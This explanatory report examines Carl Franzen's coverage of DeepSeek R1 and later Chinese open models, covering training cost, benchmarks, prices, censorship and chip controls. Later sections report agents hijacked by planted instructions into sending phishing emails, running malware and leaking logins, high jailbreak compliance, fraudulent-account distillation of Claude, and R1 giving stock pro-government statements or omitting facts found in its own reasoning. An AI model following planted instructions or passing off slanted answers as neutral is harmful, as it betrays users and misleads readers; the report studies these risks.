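# Carl Franzen's reporting on DeepSeek R1 and later Chinese open models

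## DeepSeek V3, R1 and the training-cost figure

Carl Franzen is the executive editor of VentureBeat, a US technology news site read by people who buy business software. By November 2024 he was writing about DeepSeek, a Chinese company that trains large language models, and he later covered its newer models and those of its Chinese rivals. His January 2025 articles compared DeepSeek's model R1 with o1, from the American company OpenAI, on performance, price and training cost. He reported that R1 cost five to six million dollars to train. That figure, which also ran widely in the rest of the press, needs the most explanation.

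DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that trades by algorithm. According to *DeepSeek Debates*, a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), High-Flyer bought 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips in 2021, before US export controls limited which AI chips companies may sell to China. High-Flyer spun DeepSeek off in May 2023 and funded it alone because outside investors had little interest. The two still share staff and chips, so DeepSeek's own spending is hard to isolate.

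DeepSeek's models are usually called open-weight because anyone can download their parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and run the models on their own machines. Franzen usually writes "open source", which strictly would also require the training data and code. A proprietary model such as o1 is available only through its owner's app or paid programming interface (API).

### From V3 to R1

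DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024, as SiliconANGLE's *DeepSeek open-sources new AI model with 671B parameters* (2024) reported that day. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that most of its parameters are in many small sub-networks, and only a few of these process any one token (a piece of text, often part of a word). Only 37 billion of V3's 671 billion parameters are active at a time, which reduces the computing needed to train and run it.

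DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with the same architecture as V3, on 20 January 2025. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. DeepSeek trained R1 with reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's attempts and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a first, experimental version called R1-Zero. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem in mathematics, coding or logic. Fixed rules rewarded it for a correct final answer or code that passed its tests, and separately for putting its reasoning inside the required tags.

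The training method, group relative policy optimization, compares each answer with the others in its group. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn 1, while the other 12 earn 0 (leaving the tags aside). The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the right answers more probable and the wrong ones less so, with a limit on how far the model can shift at each step. Comparing answers within a group removes the need for a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, which the older standard method uses to predict rewards.

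DeepSeek gave R1-Zero no human-written examples of reasoning at this stage, but its score on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, still rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its answers also grew longer, but they mixed Chinese with English and were hard to read. DeepSeek therefore went back to V3's base model and trained it first on a few thousand readable examples, then by reinforcement learning with an added reward for keeping to one language. The resulting model generated about 600,000 reasoning samples that passed a check for correctness. DeepSeek added about 200,000 other samples, such as writing and translation, retrained the base model on the whole set, and then used another round of reinforcement learning to produce R1.

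DeepSeek also used the same 800,000 samples for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. This gave six smaller models, from the Qwen and Llama families, some of R1's ability. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the finished V3 had also learned this way from an early model of the R1 series.

Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* (2025) attributes most of the difficulty of training R1 to its base model, V3. Reinforcement learning can only reward good answers that the model already produces occasionally, and V3 was good enough to produce them. R1's training cost therefore includes both V3, which accounts for most of the computing, and the additional training that turned V3 into R1.

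VentureBeat reported both launches. Its V3 story survives in a blog repost, Kowatek's *DeepSeek-V3, ultra-large open-source AI, outperforms Llama and Qwen on launch*, and its R1 story is on its own site. Neither shows a byline, so there is no good reason to credit Franzen with them. His own coverage goes back to 20 November 2024, when VentureBeat published *DeepSeek's first reasoning model R1-Lite-Preview turns heads*, his article on a preview version of R1. He covered the finished R1 in *Why everyone in AI is freaking out about DeepSeek* on 23 January 2025. A translated repost, *Why does DeepSeek make Western AI practitioners feel insecure*, names him as the author.

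### R1's scores against o1

In that article, Franzen wrote that R1 had scored "as high or higher" than o1 on various third-party benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks. Guo and colleagues give both models' scores on ten of them.

| Benchmark | What it tests | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | mathematics problems | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| AIME 2024 | competition mathematics | 79.8% | 79.2% |
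| SWE-bench Verified | real software engineering tasks | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| LiveCodeBench | algorithmic coding | 65.9% | 63.4% |
| DROP | reasoning over documents | 92.2 | 90.2 |
| Codeforces | programming contests (rating) | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| MMLU | general knowledge | 90.8% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | doctoral-level science | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| Aider-Polyglot | practical coding | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| SimpleQA | little-known facts | 30.1% | 47.0% |

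R1 and o1 each lead on five of the ten benchmarks. (Epoch AI counted six of eleven for o1 because DeepSeek lists Codeforces both as a rating and as a percentile.) R1 leads narrowly on MATH-500 and SWE-bench Verified, the two that Franzen singled out on 27 January. Each has 500 problems, so R1 is ahead by four or five problems on the first and one or two on the second. All the wide leads are o1's, at 17 points on SimpleQA, 8 on Aider-Polyglot and 4 on GPQA Diamond. The claim that R1 scores "as high or higher" is therefore true of the mathematics tests but false for half the benchmarks.

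The benchmarks were "third-party" only in that outsiders wrote them. DeepSeek ran them on R1 itself and copied o1's scores from OpenAI's reports, because o1's API was hard to reach from mainland China. Epoch AI expected o1 to be somewhat better overall, because laboratories tend to publish results that flatter their own models. The table does include benchmarks on which R1 did not lead, although Patel and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek had left these out. Epoch AI judged the two models comparable for most uses, which seems a fair reading of these numbers.

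### What the $5.576 million covers

The article of 23 January put the cost of training R1 at "reportedly around $5 million", according to Kowatek's repost of the English text. Four days later Franzen published a more sceptical piece, which Best of AI's *Calm down* (2025) lists under its original headline. In Kowatek's copy of that piece, *DeepSeek R1 is great, but ChatGPT still has the AI advantage* (2025), Franzen describes an investment of "under $6 million" and contrasts it with an estimated "multiple billions" for models like o1.

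The figure comes from the V3 report, which came out before R1. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips, a version of Nvidia's H100 made for the Chinese market, and reported using 2.788 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour). At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, that comes to $5.576 million. VentureBeat's own December story correctly tied the sum to V3 and stated the rental assumption, but Franzen left out both details when he later used the figure.

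The figure excludes the large cost of earlier research and "ablation" experiments, as DeepSeek itself stated. Ablations are trial runs in which engineers change or remove one component to find out what it contributes. The figure also excludes salaries and the cost of buying the chips, except that the rental rate stands in for the chip cost during the hours of the final run.

Some readers suspected that DeepSeek had understated even the narrow figure. Epoch AI checked it and found it plausible. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek's cluster could do that in the reported 55 days or so at only about 23% of its theoretical speed. Epoch AI thought the run was, if anything, expensive for a model of this design.

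The stronger criticism is about how people interpreted the figure. In *Written Testimony* to the science committee of the US House of Representatives, Gregory Allen pointed to the hundreds of experiments behind the final run and objected to comparing $5 million with the hundreds of millions that American firms are said to need. He also said the figure omitted post-training, but V3's accounts include it, at $10,000. Patel and colleagues compared the $6 million headline figure to quoting one item from a product's bill of materials as the price of the whole product. They estimated DeepSeek's hardware spending over its history at well above $500 million, its total capital cost for servers at about $1.6 billion, and the cost of operating them at $944 million.

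These are an analyst firm's estimates, and they rest on its belief that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, the family that includes the H100 and H800. They are no better than the $6 million figure as a measure of R1's cost, because the machines also serve High-Flyer's trading and DeepSeek's other research, answer users' queries, and will train other models. Another VentureBeat story, updated on 27 January, the day of Franzen's second article, cautioned that DeepSeek's full budget was unknown and "certainly more" than $6 million. NBC Connecticut's *DeepSeek shocked the AI world this week. Here's how tech CEOs responded* also attached the $6 million figure to R1, as Franzen had.

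No one outside DeepSeek knew in January what the step from V3 to R1 had cost. Epoch AI estimated about $1 million. Patel and colleagues suspected that DeepSeek had kept the cost quiet because it would reveal that the company had more chips than its account implied. DeepSeek published its first figure in September 2025, in the *Nature* version of the R1 paper. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* reported that figure as $294,000, using 512 H800 chips. The paper's supplement breaks down this cost, again at $2 an hour, and its figures can be added to those for V3.

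| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: main training run | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

The total is $5.87 million, so "under $6 million" is true of R1 if it means only what it would have cost to rent the chips for the final runs of both models. Franzen could not have known this, and "investment" was still the wrong word. The September figure is also incomplete. It covers only H800 hours, so it leaves out DeepSeek's first trial of the method, on a smaller model using A100 chips. It does weaken the suspicion about hidden chips, at least for the final run, which used 512 chips, a quarter of the number that trained V3.

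The other half of Franzen's comparison is weaker, because he gave no source for "multiple billions" and public statements about single models are far lower. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that training its foundation models cost "much more" than $100 million, but gave no details, according to TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K*. Patel and colleagues put the cost of training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the American company Anthropic, in the tens of millions of dollars.

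Franzen compares DeepSeek's $5.6 million with the billions that a leading laboratory spends across the whole company, on chips, staff and failed experiments. The comparable figure for DeepSeek is SemiAnalysis's estimate of $1.6 billion for servers. The $5.6 million should instead be compared with the tens of millions spent on training Claude 3.5 Sonnet. By that measure, DeepSeek trained a strong model for perhaps a quarter to a twentieth of the American cost. That is a real achievement, but the difference is much smaller than the factor of several hundred that Franzen's comparison implies.

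### R1's price against o1's

Customer prices are better documented than the developers' spending. API customers pay one rate per million tokens they send and a higher rate per million tokens the model generates. Input costs less if it repeats an earlier request and the provider has cached it. In his 27 January article, Franzen gave a single price per million tokens for each company, $0.14 for DeepSeek and $7.50 for OpenAI, without stating which kind of token he meant.

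Franzen's prices of $7.50 for o1 and $0.14 for R1 are almost certainly for cached input. VentureBeat's launch story listed o1 at $15 for input and $60 for output, and R1 at $0.55 and $2.19. S&P Global gives the same prices for o1 and the same output price for R1. Franzen's $7.50 is half of o1's ordinary input price. *DeepSeek Releases an OpenAI-Comparable Large Language Model* (Halfacree, 2025) gives a range of $0.14 to $0.55 for R1's input, which puts Franzen's $0.14 at the bottom. That is about a quarter of R1's ordinary input price, and DeepSeek's discount for cached input on V3 was similar, from $0.27 to $0.07.

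R1 was about 54 times cheaper than o1 for cached input. It was about 27 times cheaper for both new input and output, so the mix of the two hardly matters. A customer who sent a million new tokens and received a million back would have paid $2.74 for R1 and $75 for o1. The length of the answers could matter, because customers pay for every reasoning step the model writes out. Epoch AI thought R1's answers might be shorter on average but was unsure.

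The saving on list prices was 96%, so Franzen's earlier description of DeepSeek's API as "more than 90% cheaper" was accurate. The same article quoted the commentator Matt Bruenig's figure of 99.5%, which these prices do not support. App users needed a ChatGPT subscription of at least $20 a month to use o1, while DeepSeek's chatbot was free.

Epoch AI attributed most of the 27-fold price gap between OpenAI's model and R1 to profit margins rather than running costs, with OpenAI charging a large markup and DeepSeek very little. Patel and colleagues likewise believed that DeepSeek was selling at cost to win customers. They did credit DeepSeek with a real saving, because V3 compresses its working memory of a conversation, which cuts the memory needed per query by about 93%. But they also noted that Google had released a reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a month before R1 and at a lower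 price, and that it received far less attention.

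## 23 January 2025: censorship, security and chip controls

R1 got much of its publicity because it was easy to access. In *Why everyone in AI is freaking out about DeepSeek*, which VentureBeat published three days after R1's release, Franzen described a free website and phone app that let Americans use R1 with web search, a combination OpenAI did not yet offer with o1. The downloadable version had quickly climbed the most-downloaded list on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and people had already retrained it for particular tasks. Franzen admitted that his headline was "hyperbolic" but reported real alarm in Silicon Valley.

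Franzen found it ironic that a Chinese company was giving away the kind of model that OpenAI sold, when OpenAI's founders had set out to spread AI widely. He quoted Jim Fan, a research manager at Nvidia, who wrote that a non-US company was "keeping the original mission of OpenAI alive". Franzen mentioned reports that DeepSeek had trained on ChatGPT's output, but he did not look into them.

Franzen ended his article with a comparison from an X user, who had asked whether DeepSeek would become the Android of language models. Android, Google's open-source phone system, took most of the market for a while. Apple's closed iPhone kept the expensive end and then expanded into the lower end until it had nearly 60% of American smartphones. Franzen thought OpenAI might survive in the same way, though he suspected that lower prices and greater control could win business customers for DeepSeek. The comparison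 probably makes OpenAI's position look stronger than it is, because a company can often switch models by pointing its software at a different API, while people who change phones lose apps and habits.

Franzen also predicted that R1 would not be the last Chinese model to threaten the American AI leaders. His example was Doubao-1.5-pro, which TikTok's owner ByteDance had released the day before. He reported that it matched OpenAI's GPT-4o at one-fiftieth of the cost.

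### Tiananmen Square and ChatGPT's refusals

Franzen tried DeepSeek's iOS app in the United States and found that it would not answer questions about Tiananmen Square, where the Chinese military violently ended pro-democracy protests in 1989. He wrote that he took free expression extremely seriously as a journalist, but noted that ChatGPT also refuses harmless questions, especially about sex. He conceded that this was not "an apples-to-apples comparison", but still found it hard to warn readers off R1 over censorship or security. He argued that Americans already buy many Chinese goods and that anyone can download R1, run it offline and retrain it.

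The point about trade is weak because import figures don't show whether a particular model is safe to use. The comparison with ChatGPT has more merit. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "global" censorship, which most developers' models share, from "local" censorship, which reflects one developer's policies or politics. It reports that OpenAI's o3-mini-high refused about 83% of an existing set of 1,156 prompts on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). Many of those prompts asked for something harmful, so a high refusal rate is poor evidence of political censorship.

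The models differ much more clearly on plain political questions. For *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When the questions were in Chinese, DeepSeek refused about 36% and GPT-4o none. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for models from outside China. The differences in refusal rates were smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, so a general technical weakness is unlikely to explain them.

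China's 2023 rules on generative AI are a more likely explanation. They require services to uphold "core socialist values", and services that could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment before release. ChatGLM, a Chinese model that predates the rules, refused only 10% of the questions. Pan and Xu suspect that the rules matter but caution that this kind of comparison cannot prove it.

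Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, ran a more controlled test, using requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changing only the place names and the word for the government. Four Chinese models, among them DeepSeek and Kimi, refused 86% of the requests set in China, 24% of those set in a foreign democracy and 29% of those set in an invented place. They even refused more than half of the requests to organise people in support of the government. Four American models refused 23% of the requests set in China and none of those set abroad. Franzen was therefore right that American models also refuse harmless requests, but they refuse far fewer about Chinese politics than the Chinese models do.

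### What running R1 locally changes

Franzen's test could not show where the refusal came from. The app sends conversations to DeepSeek's servers, and software around the model can block an answer. The model may also have learned in training to avoid the subject. A company that runs the downloaded model on its own machines keeps its data in-house and bypasses the app's filter, but the model would still avoid the subject if it had been trained to.

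Evidence of the danger to data emerged within days. Wiz, a cloud-security company, found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It held more than a million log entries, dating back to 6 January, including secret keys and users' chat histories in plain text. DeepSeek closed it promptly after Wiz reported it. By 31 January, eight days after Franzen's article, *Fortune* had covered the exposure in *Researchers say DeepSeek left sensitive information exposed, including users’ chat histories* (Nolan, 2025). In its April report, *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025), the House Select Committee on the CCP accused the app of sending Americans' data to China. Franzen's advice to run the model offline addresses both problems.

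Using the model outside the official app also removes the app's filter, which can censor more than the model itself does. Naseh and colleagues found that official web chatbots censored many prompts that the downloadable versions answered. The difference was especially large for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, which answered almost everything when they ran it themselves.

Naseh and colleagues found censorship in R1's own weights. They gathered questions from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o on subjects that censors had removed from the Chinese internet, dropped any that American models flagged as unsafe, and kept the 10,030 that R1 censored. Because that set contains only questions R1 censored, they also wrote 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive topics. R1 censored every question on 66 of the topics and more than 90% on 86 of them. The lowest rate was two-thirds, on the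 Great Leap Forward.

Only about 3% of the censored answers in the larger set were outright refusals like the one Franzen received. In the rest, R1 skipped its usual reasoning and gave a stock statement favourable to China. Its reply to a question about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, for example, was that Taiwan had always been part of China. A reader unfamiliar with the subject could mistake such a reply for an ordinary answer.

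Naseh and colleagues then gave the same 10,030 English prompts to other models.

| Model | Share of prompts censored |
|---|---|
| R1 | 100% (by selection) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 13.4% |
| Six smaller models distilled from R1 | 0.15% to 0.30% |
| QwQ-32B, run locally | 0.13% |
| R1 1776, Perplexity's retrained R1 | 0% |

V3 and R1 share a base model, so the difference between them suggests that most of R1's censorship came from its later training. Franzen suggested that people could run R1 "on-device", which on a phone or an ordinary laptop means running a distilled model, because the full R1 takes up about 671 gigabytes even at one byte per parameter.

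The evidence on those smaller models conflicts. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated search for subjects that a model refuses. The search showed that the 70-billion-parameter distilled version refused a range of topics sensitive to the CCP, including Taiwan, Tibet and human rights. Naseh and colleagues found censorship in only 0.15% of that model's answers. The two teams asked the model for different things, which may explain part of the disagreement, but a company would be unwise to assume that a distilled model is free of censorship.

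Censorship also depends on the task. R1 showed none when Naseh and colleagues asked it to summarise or translate sensitive articles, which is reassuring for a business that mainly wants to process documents. Open questions are riskier. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit of DeepSeek, found that the model's final answers left out facts that appeared in its written reasoning.

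Franzen's last defence was that users could retrain R1 "at will". Perplexity, an American AI search company, did so within weeks. eWeek reported that Perplexity said it could not use R1 until it had dealt with the bias and censorship. According to Naseh and colleagues, Perplexity retrained the model on 40,000 prompts covering about 300 censored topics. *R1 1776*, Perplexity's description of the retrained model, reports a check on more than 1,000 sensitive examples and no loss of reasoning ability.

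The retraining worked, in that Naseh and colleagues found no censorship in R1 1776, but its answers may be less accurate than the original R1's. They had also found a way to make the original answer nearly all the censored prompts without retraining. On a sample of 600 prompts, two OpenAI models rated the original's answers more accurate in 58% and 62.5% of cases. In one answer, R1 1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader at Tiananmen. No human experts checked the ratings, so this evidence is suggestive at most.

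Compression can also bring back some of the censorship. Many users store a model's parameters at lower precision to save memory. Rager and colleagues found that an 8-bit copy of the 70-billion-parameter R1 1776 refused ten groups of topics that the full-precision version answered. Perplexity had been serving the compressed version to its API customers, and had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes R1's censorship as neither a detachable mask nor a permanent part of the model, which fits these results. Retraining can remove the censorship, but few companies can afford to retrain a model of R1's size, and those that use someone else's version need to test the exact copy they will run.

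### Security tests of Chinese open models

Franzen treated security as something a company could fix by working offline, which prevents leaks but does not fix weaknesses in how the model behaves. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested for such weaknesses in 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares R1, its update R1-0528 and the later V3.1 with three models from OpenAI and one from Anthropic.

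One set of tests involved agents, which are models that use tools such as email to carry out tasks. An attacker can try to hijack an agent by planting instructions in material it reads. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely as the leading American models to follow such instructions. In the simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' login details. An agent on a company's own servers faces the same danger whenever it reads outside material.

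CAISI also tried a common jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests to get round a model's safeguards. R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, while the American models complied with 8%. On political questions, the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading CCP narratives as the American models. CAISI is not neutral, since President Trump's AI plan directed it to study Chinese models and the commerce secretary presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates". Still, differences this large are hard to explain by slanted test design alone, and the censorship findings agree with the academic work.

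NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* covers a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2025. In Chinese, the model's answers agreed with about 26% of the CCP talking points tested, roughly the same as R1-0528. The figure was 7% in English and lower still in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI had enlarged its question set, so these scores are not comparable with the earlier ones. An American company that tests only in English could easily miss most of the problem. Liu and colleagues similarly found that Chinese models evaded the request without openly refusing in 23% of their Chinese answers but only 2% of their English ones.

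By July 2026 there were signs of progress on hijacking. NIST (2026) judged GLM-5.2 potentially more robust against hijacking and jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models it had tested. It added that users who host any open-weight model themselves can get round its safeguards. This is a drawback of the freedom Franzen valued, whichever country the model comes from. According to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Moonshot's Kimi K3 attempted offensive cyber operations in government tests the same month, and its safeguards did not stop it. Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models, completing on average 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the American models.

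### The H800 and the chip controls

Franzen wrote that DeepSeek had trained R1 with far fewer chips, under a "strict embargo" by the United States. "Embargo" is too strong, because until October 2023 Chinese companies could legally buy the H800, the chip DeepSeek used.

The first controls, in October 2022, barred a chip from export to China only if it exceeded two limits, one on computing speed and one on how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia's H100 exceeded both. To keep the H800 under the second limit, Nvidia gave it slower connections but left most of its computing speed intact. In October 2023 the US government dropped the data-exchange test, which made the H800 illegal to export to China. A weaker chip, the H20, was still legal in January 2025. It is worse than the H800 for training models but better for running them.

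Sheehan and Winter-Levy (2025) conclude in *Chips, China, and a Lot of Money*, a Carnegie Endowment explainer, that DeepSeek acquired most of its training chips while the sales were legal. Dario Amodei, chief executive of DeepSeek's competitor Anthropic, was more suspicious in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He noted that SemiAnalysis's estimate of 50,000 Hopper chips included H100s, which DeepSeek could only have obtained through smuggling, but he was not sure that the estimate was right. Nvidia stated that DeepSeek's work complied fully with the controls.

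Franzen gave his readers only the case against the controls. He quoted the web entrepreneur Arnaud Bertrand, who called R1 "a massive indictment" of American policy and thought that DeepSeek might not have managed it without the restrictions. In Bertrand's view, scarcity forced Chinese engineers to become efficient. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) similarly argues that the controls may be speeding up China's progress. Sheehan also thought that DeepSeek's efficiency was probably a side effect of the controls. Amodei disagreed and credited the talent of DeepSeek's engineers. If the estimate of 50,000 chips was right, DeepSeek had perhaps a third to a half as many as the major American AI companies, so it was not much shorter of chips than they were.

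Even if Bertrand is right about the cause, that does not show the controls failed. Amodei argued that efficiency makes chips more valuable. If a new method halves the cost of reaching a given level of ability, from $10 million to $5 million, a company with $10 million will usually still spend all of it and get a better model. Companies with more chips therefore gain more from the same discovery. Amodei expected the most advanced systems of 2026 and 2027 to need millions of chips. In his view, the controls were meant to keep China from getting that many, not to stop it from getting a few tens of thousands.

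Winter-Levy similarly pointed out that DeepSeek's chief executive had named access to computing power as the company's main obstacle. More chips allow more experiments and more training data, and serving a model to billions of people takes far more computing than training one. In Winter-Levy's view, R1 disproved the most optimistic hope for the controls, that they would keep China from building any highly capable model, but did little to disprove the more modest claim that they slow China down.

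R1 was a poor test of the chip controls, because DeepSeek probably bought most of its chips before the 2023 rules closed the loophole. Later models are a better test. In January 2025 Amodei judged V3 to be close to American models that were seven to ten months older. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) put DeepSeek's newest model about eight months behind the American frontier in April 2026, although DeepSeek's own benchmark results implied about two. The methods differ, but on these estimates DeepSeek neither caught up nor fell further behind in those 15 months. This is some evidence against both Bertrand's view that the policy backfired and Winter-Levy's suggestion that the American lead could grow as newer chips came into use. The controls may still have slowed China down, but nobody can observe how large the gap would have been without them.

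## 24 to 27 January 2025: the market fall and the case for calm

VentureBeat's next article on R1 collected reactions from American technology leaders, most of them admiring. Kowatek's copy, *Tech leaders respond to the rapid rise of DeepSeek*, has no byline, so this report credits the article to VentureBeat rather than to Franzen. The article quotes a post that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made "today", which Tech Edition's *DeepSeek sparks debate in Silicon Valley* dates to 24 January 2025. Andreessen called R1 one of the most impressive breakthroughs he had ever seen and, because it was open, "a profound gift to the world".

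Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought that open models were overtaking proprietary ones, and that it was a mistake to conclude that China was overtaking the United States. DeepSeek had built on other people's open work, including Meta's PyTorch software and Llama models, and had published its own ideas for others to use. This view suited Meta, which had staked its AI strategy on open models. It also went further than the evidence, because R1 was roughly level with o1, and NIST later put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the best American models.

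Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, promised that Llama 4 would become the leading model in 2025. He planned to invest $60–65 billion that year, finish it with more than 1.3 million graphics chips, and build a data centre large enough to cover a significant part of Manhattan. VentureBeat took this to mean that Zuckerberg did not think DeepSeek's approach of using far fewer chips was right for Meta. Three days later, investors were asking whether spending on that scale made sense.

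### Nvidia's fall on 27 January

DeepSeek's app had 1.6 million downloads by 25 January and reached first place in the iPhone app stores of the United States and five other countries, according to Rai and Purnell's *What is China's DeepSeek* (2025). On Monday 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, cutting its market value by $589 billion. NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap* calls this the biggest one-day loss ever for a US company. ASML, a Dutch company that makes chipmaking machines, also fell sharply.

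For two years investors had bet that better AI would need ever more of Nvidia's most advanced chips. If DeepSeek could match o1 with a small number of weaker chips, other developers might do the same, and Nvidia might never receive the orders that investors had priced into its shares. That reasoning also explains why Meta's shares opened lower but closed higher, since Meta buys chips and would gain if AI needed fewer of them.

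The information behind Monday's panic was already public. DeepSeek had published its training cost a month earlier and released R1 a week earlier. The app's sudden popularity seems to have brought both to investors' attention. Many also took the cost figure to mean more than it did.

One reply was that cheaper AI would lead people to use more of it. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. Pat Gelsinger, a former chief executive of Intel, argued similarly that making computing much cheaper expands the market for it, and he concluded by thanking the DeepSeek team (Colvin, 2025).

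The argument works only if use grows faster than the computing needed for each answer falls. Suppose each answer needs a tenth of the computing it did before. If people then ask for five times as many answers, total demand for computing halves, but if they ask for twenty times as many, it doubles. Nobody could know in January 2025 which case was closer to the truth.

OpenAI's staff based their argument on what models could do with more computing, rather than on how customers would respond. In posts collected in *DeepSeek Lemon, It's Wednesday*, Stephen McAleer wrote that if a reasoning model could do so well with little computing, it could do far more with a lot. His colleague Noam Brown called better algorithms and more computing complementary. The writer Jon Stokes added that reasoning models use a lot of chips, and said he could not see why Nvidia had fallen. Futurism reported that Sam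 Altman called more computing "more important now than ever before".

Altman and his staff had an interest in saying so, because OpenAI was raising money to buy computing power. The AI researcher Andrew Ng instead emphasized in *Three takeaways from DeepSeek's big week* that scaling up is not the only path to progress and that better algorithms were rapidly reducing training costs. The two views are compatible because, as Amodei argued about the chip controls, developers tend to put their savings into training better models.

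### Franzen's article of 27 January

Franzen published *Calm down: DeepSeek-R1 is great, but ChatGPT's product advantage is far from over* on the day of the crash. Improve the News' page *Carl Franzen* quotes a sentence from it. In Kowatek's copy of the article, Franzen called DeepSeek's gains "revolutionary" but thought opinion had swung too far in its favour.

He argued that R1 owed much of its success to American work, and that ChatGPT could understand images, generate them and hold spoken conversations, none of which R1 could do. He thought the investors' panic was therefore "premature and overblown".

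In his article four days earlier, Franzen had reported Silicon Valley's alarm and found it hard to warn readers off R1. Now he urged them not to "jump on the DeepSeek hype train" and told them that OpenAI had never paid him. His view of R1 had changed less than his tone. Both articles praised its performance and price, and the first had already suggested that OpenAI might survive as Apple did against Android.

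Franzen also wrote that a Chinese AI product had become the most popular in the world for the first time. The App Store ranking does not support that, because it measures recent downloads rather than how many people use an app. ChatGPT already had hundreds of millions of users.

### How much R1 owed to OpenAI

Franzen traced R1's American origins to the transformer, the network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that nearly all large language models use. This is true, but OpenAI's models are also built on the transformer. His point about o1 is stronger, because OpenAI's preview of o1 in September 2024 showed that training a model to reason at length was worthwhile. DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model about two months later.

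His most serious claim was that the data DeepSeek used to fine-tune V3, and partly reused for R1, had "many indicators" of coming from OpenAI's GPT-4o. He did not say what these indicators were or who had found them. V3 sometimes called itself ChatGPT, but a model can learn to do this from ChatGPT conversations posted online.

OpenAI made its own accusation within days. *OpenAI Accuses DeepSeek of Knowledge Distillation* (Yadav, 2025) reported on 30 January that the company believed DeepSeek had used its work to build a cheaper rival. *Fortune* (2025) explained that OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from users, but the model's visible answers were still set out in steps, which might have been enough to help train a competitor. It also said that OpenAI would find distillation difficult to prove.

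DeepSeek responded in September 2025, in the exchange with referees that *Nature* published alongside the R1 paper. *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (Gibney, 2025) reports that the company denied R1 had learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that V3's training text came from the web and so included some AI-generated material. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face could not rule out copying, but thought other labs' replications showed that DeepSeek's method probably worked without it.

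The denial concerned reasoning examples, so it did not settle Franzen's claim about V3's fine-tuning data. Even if he was right about that data, his conclusion that R1 would "almost certainly not exist" without GPT-4o and o1 is too strong. DeepSeek reused V3's fine-tuning data only as part of the roughly 200,000 samples for writing, translation and similar tasks. R1-Zero had already learned to reason without any examples to imitate. GPT-4o's answers could have improved R1's prose but probably did not teach it to reason.

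### The accusations of 2026

American companies made more detailed accusations in February 2026. OpenAI told the House Select Committee on the CCP that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect its models' outputs, according to Just Security. Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude.

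Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* attributes about 150,000 of these exchanges to DeepSeek, less than 1% of the total, and 3.4 million to Moonshot. Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer, which produces training examples. Others asked for harmless alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably so that DeepSeek could use Claude's answers to train its own models to avoid those subjects, the kind of censorship Franzen had met in the app.

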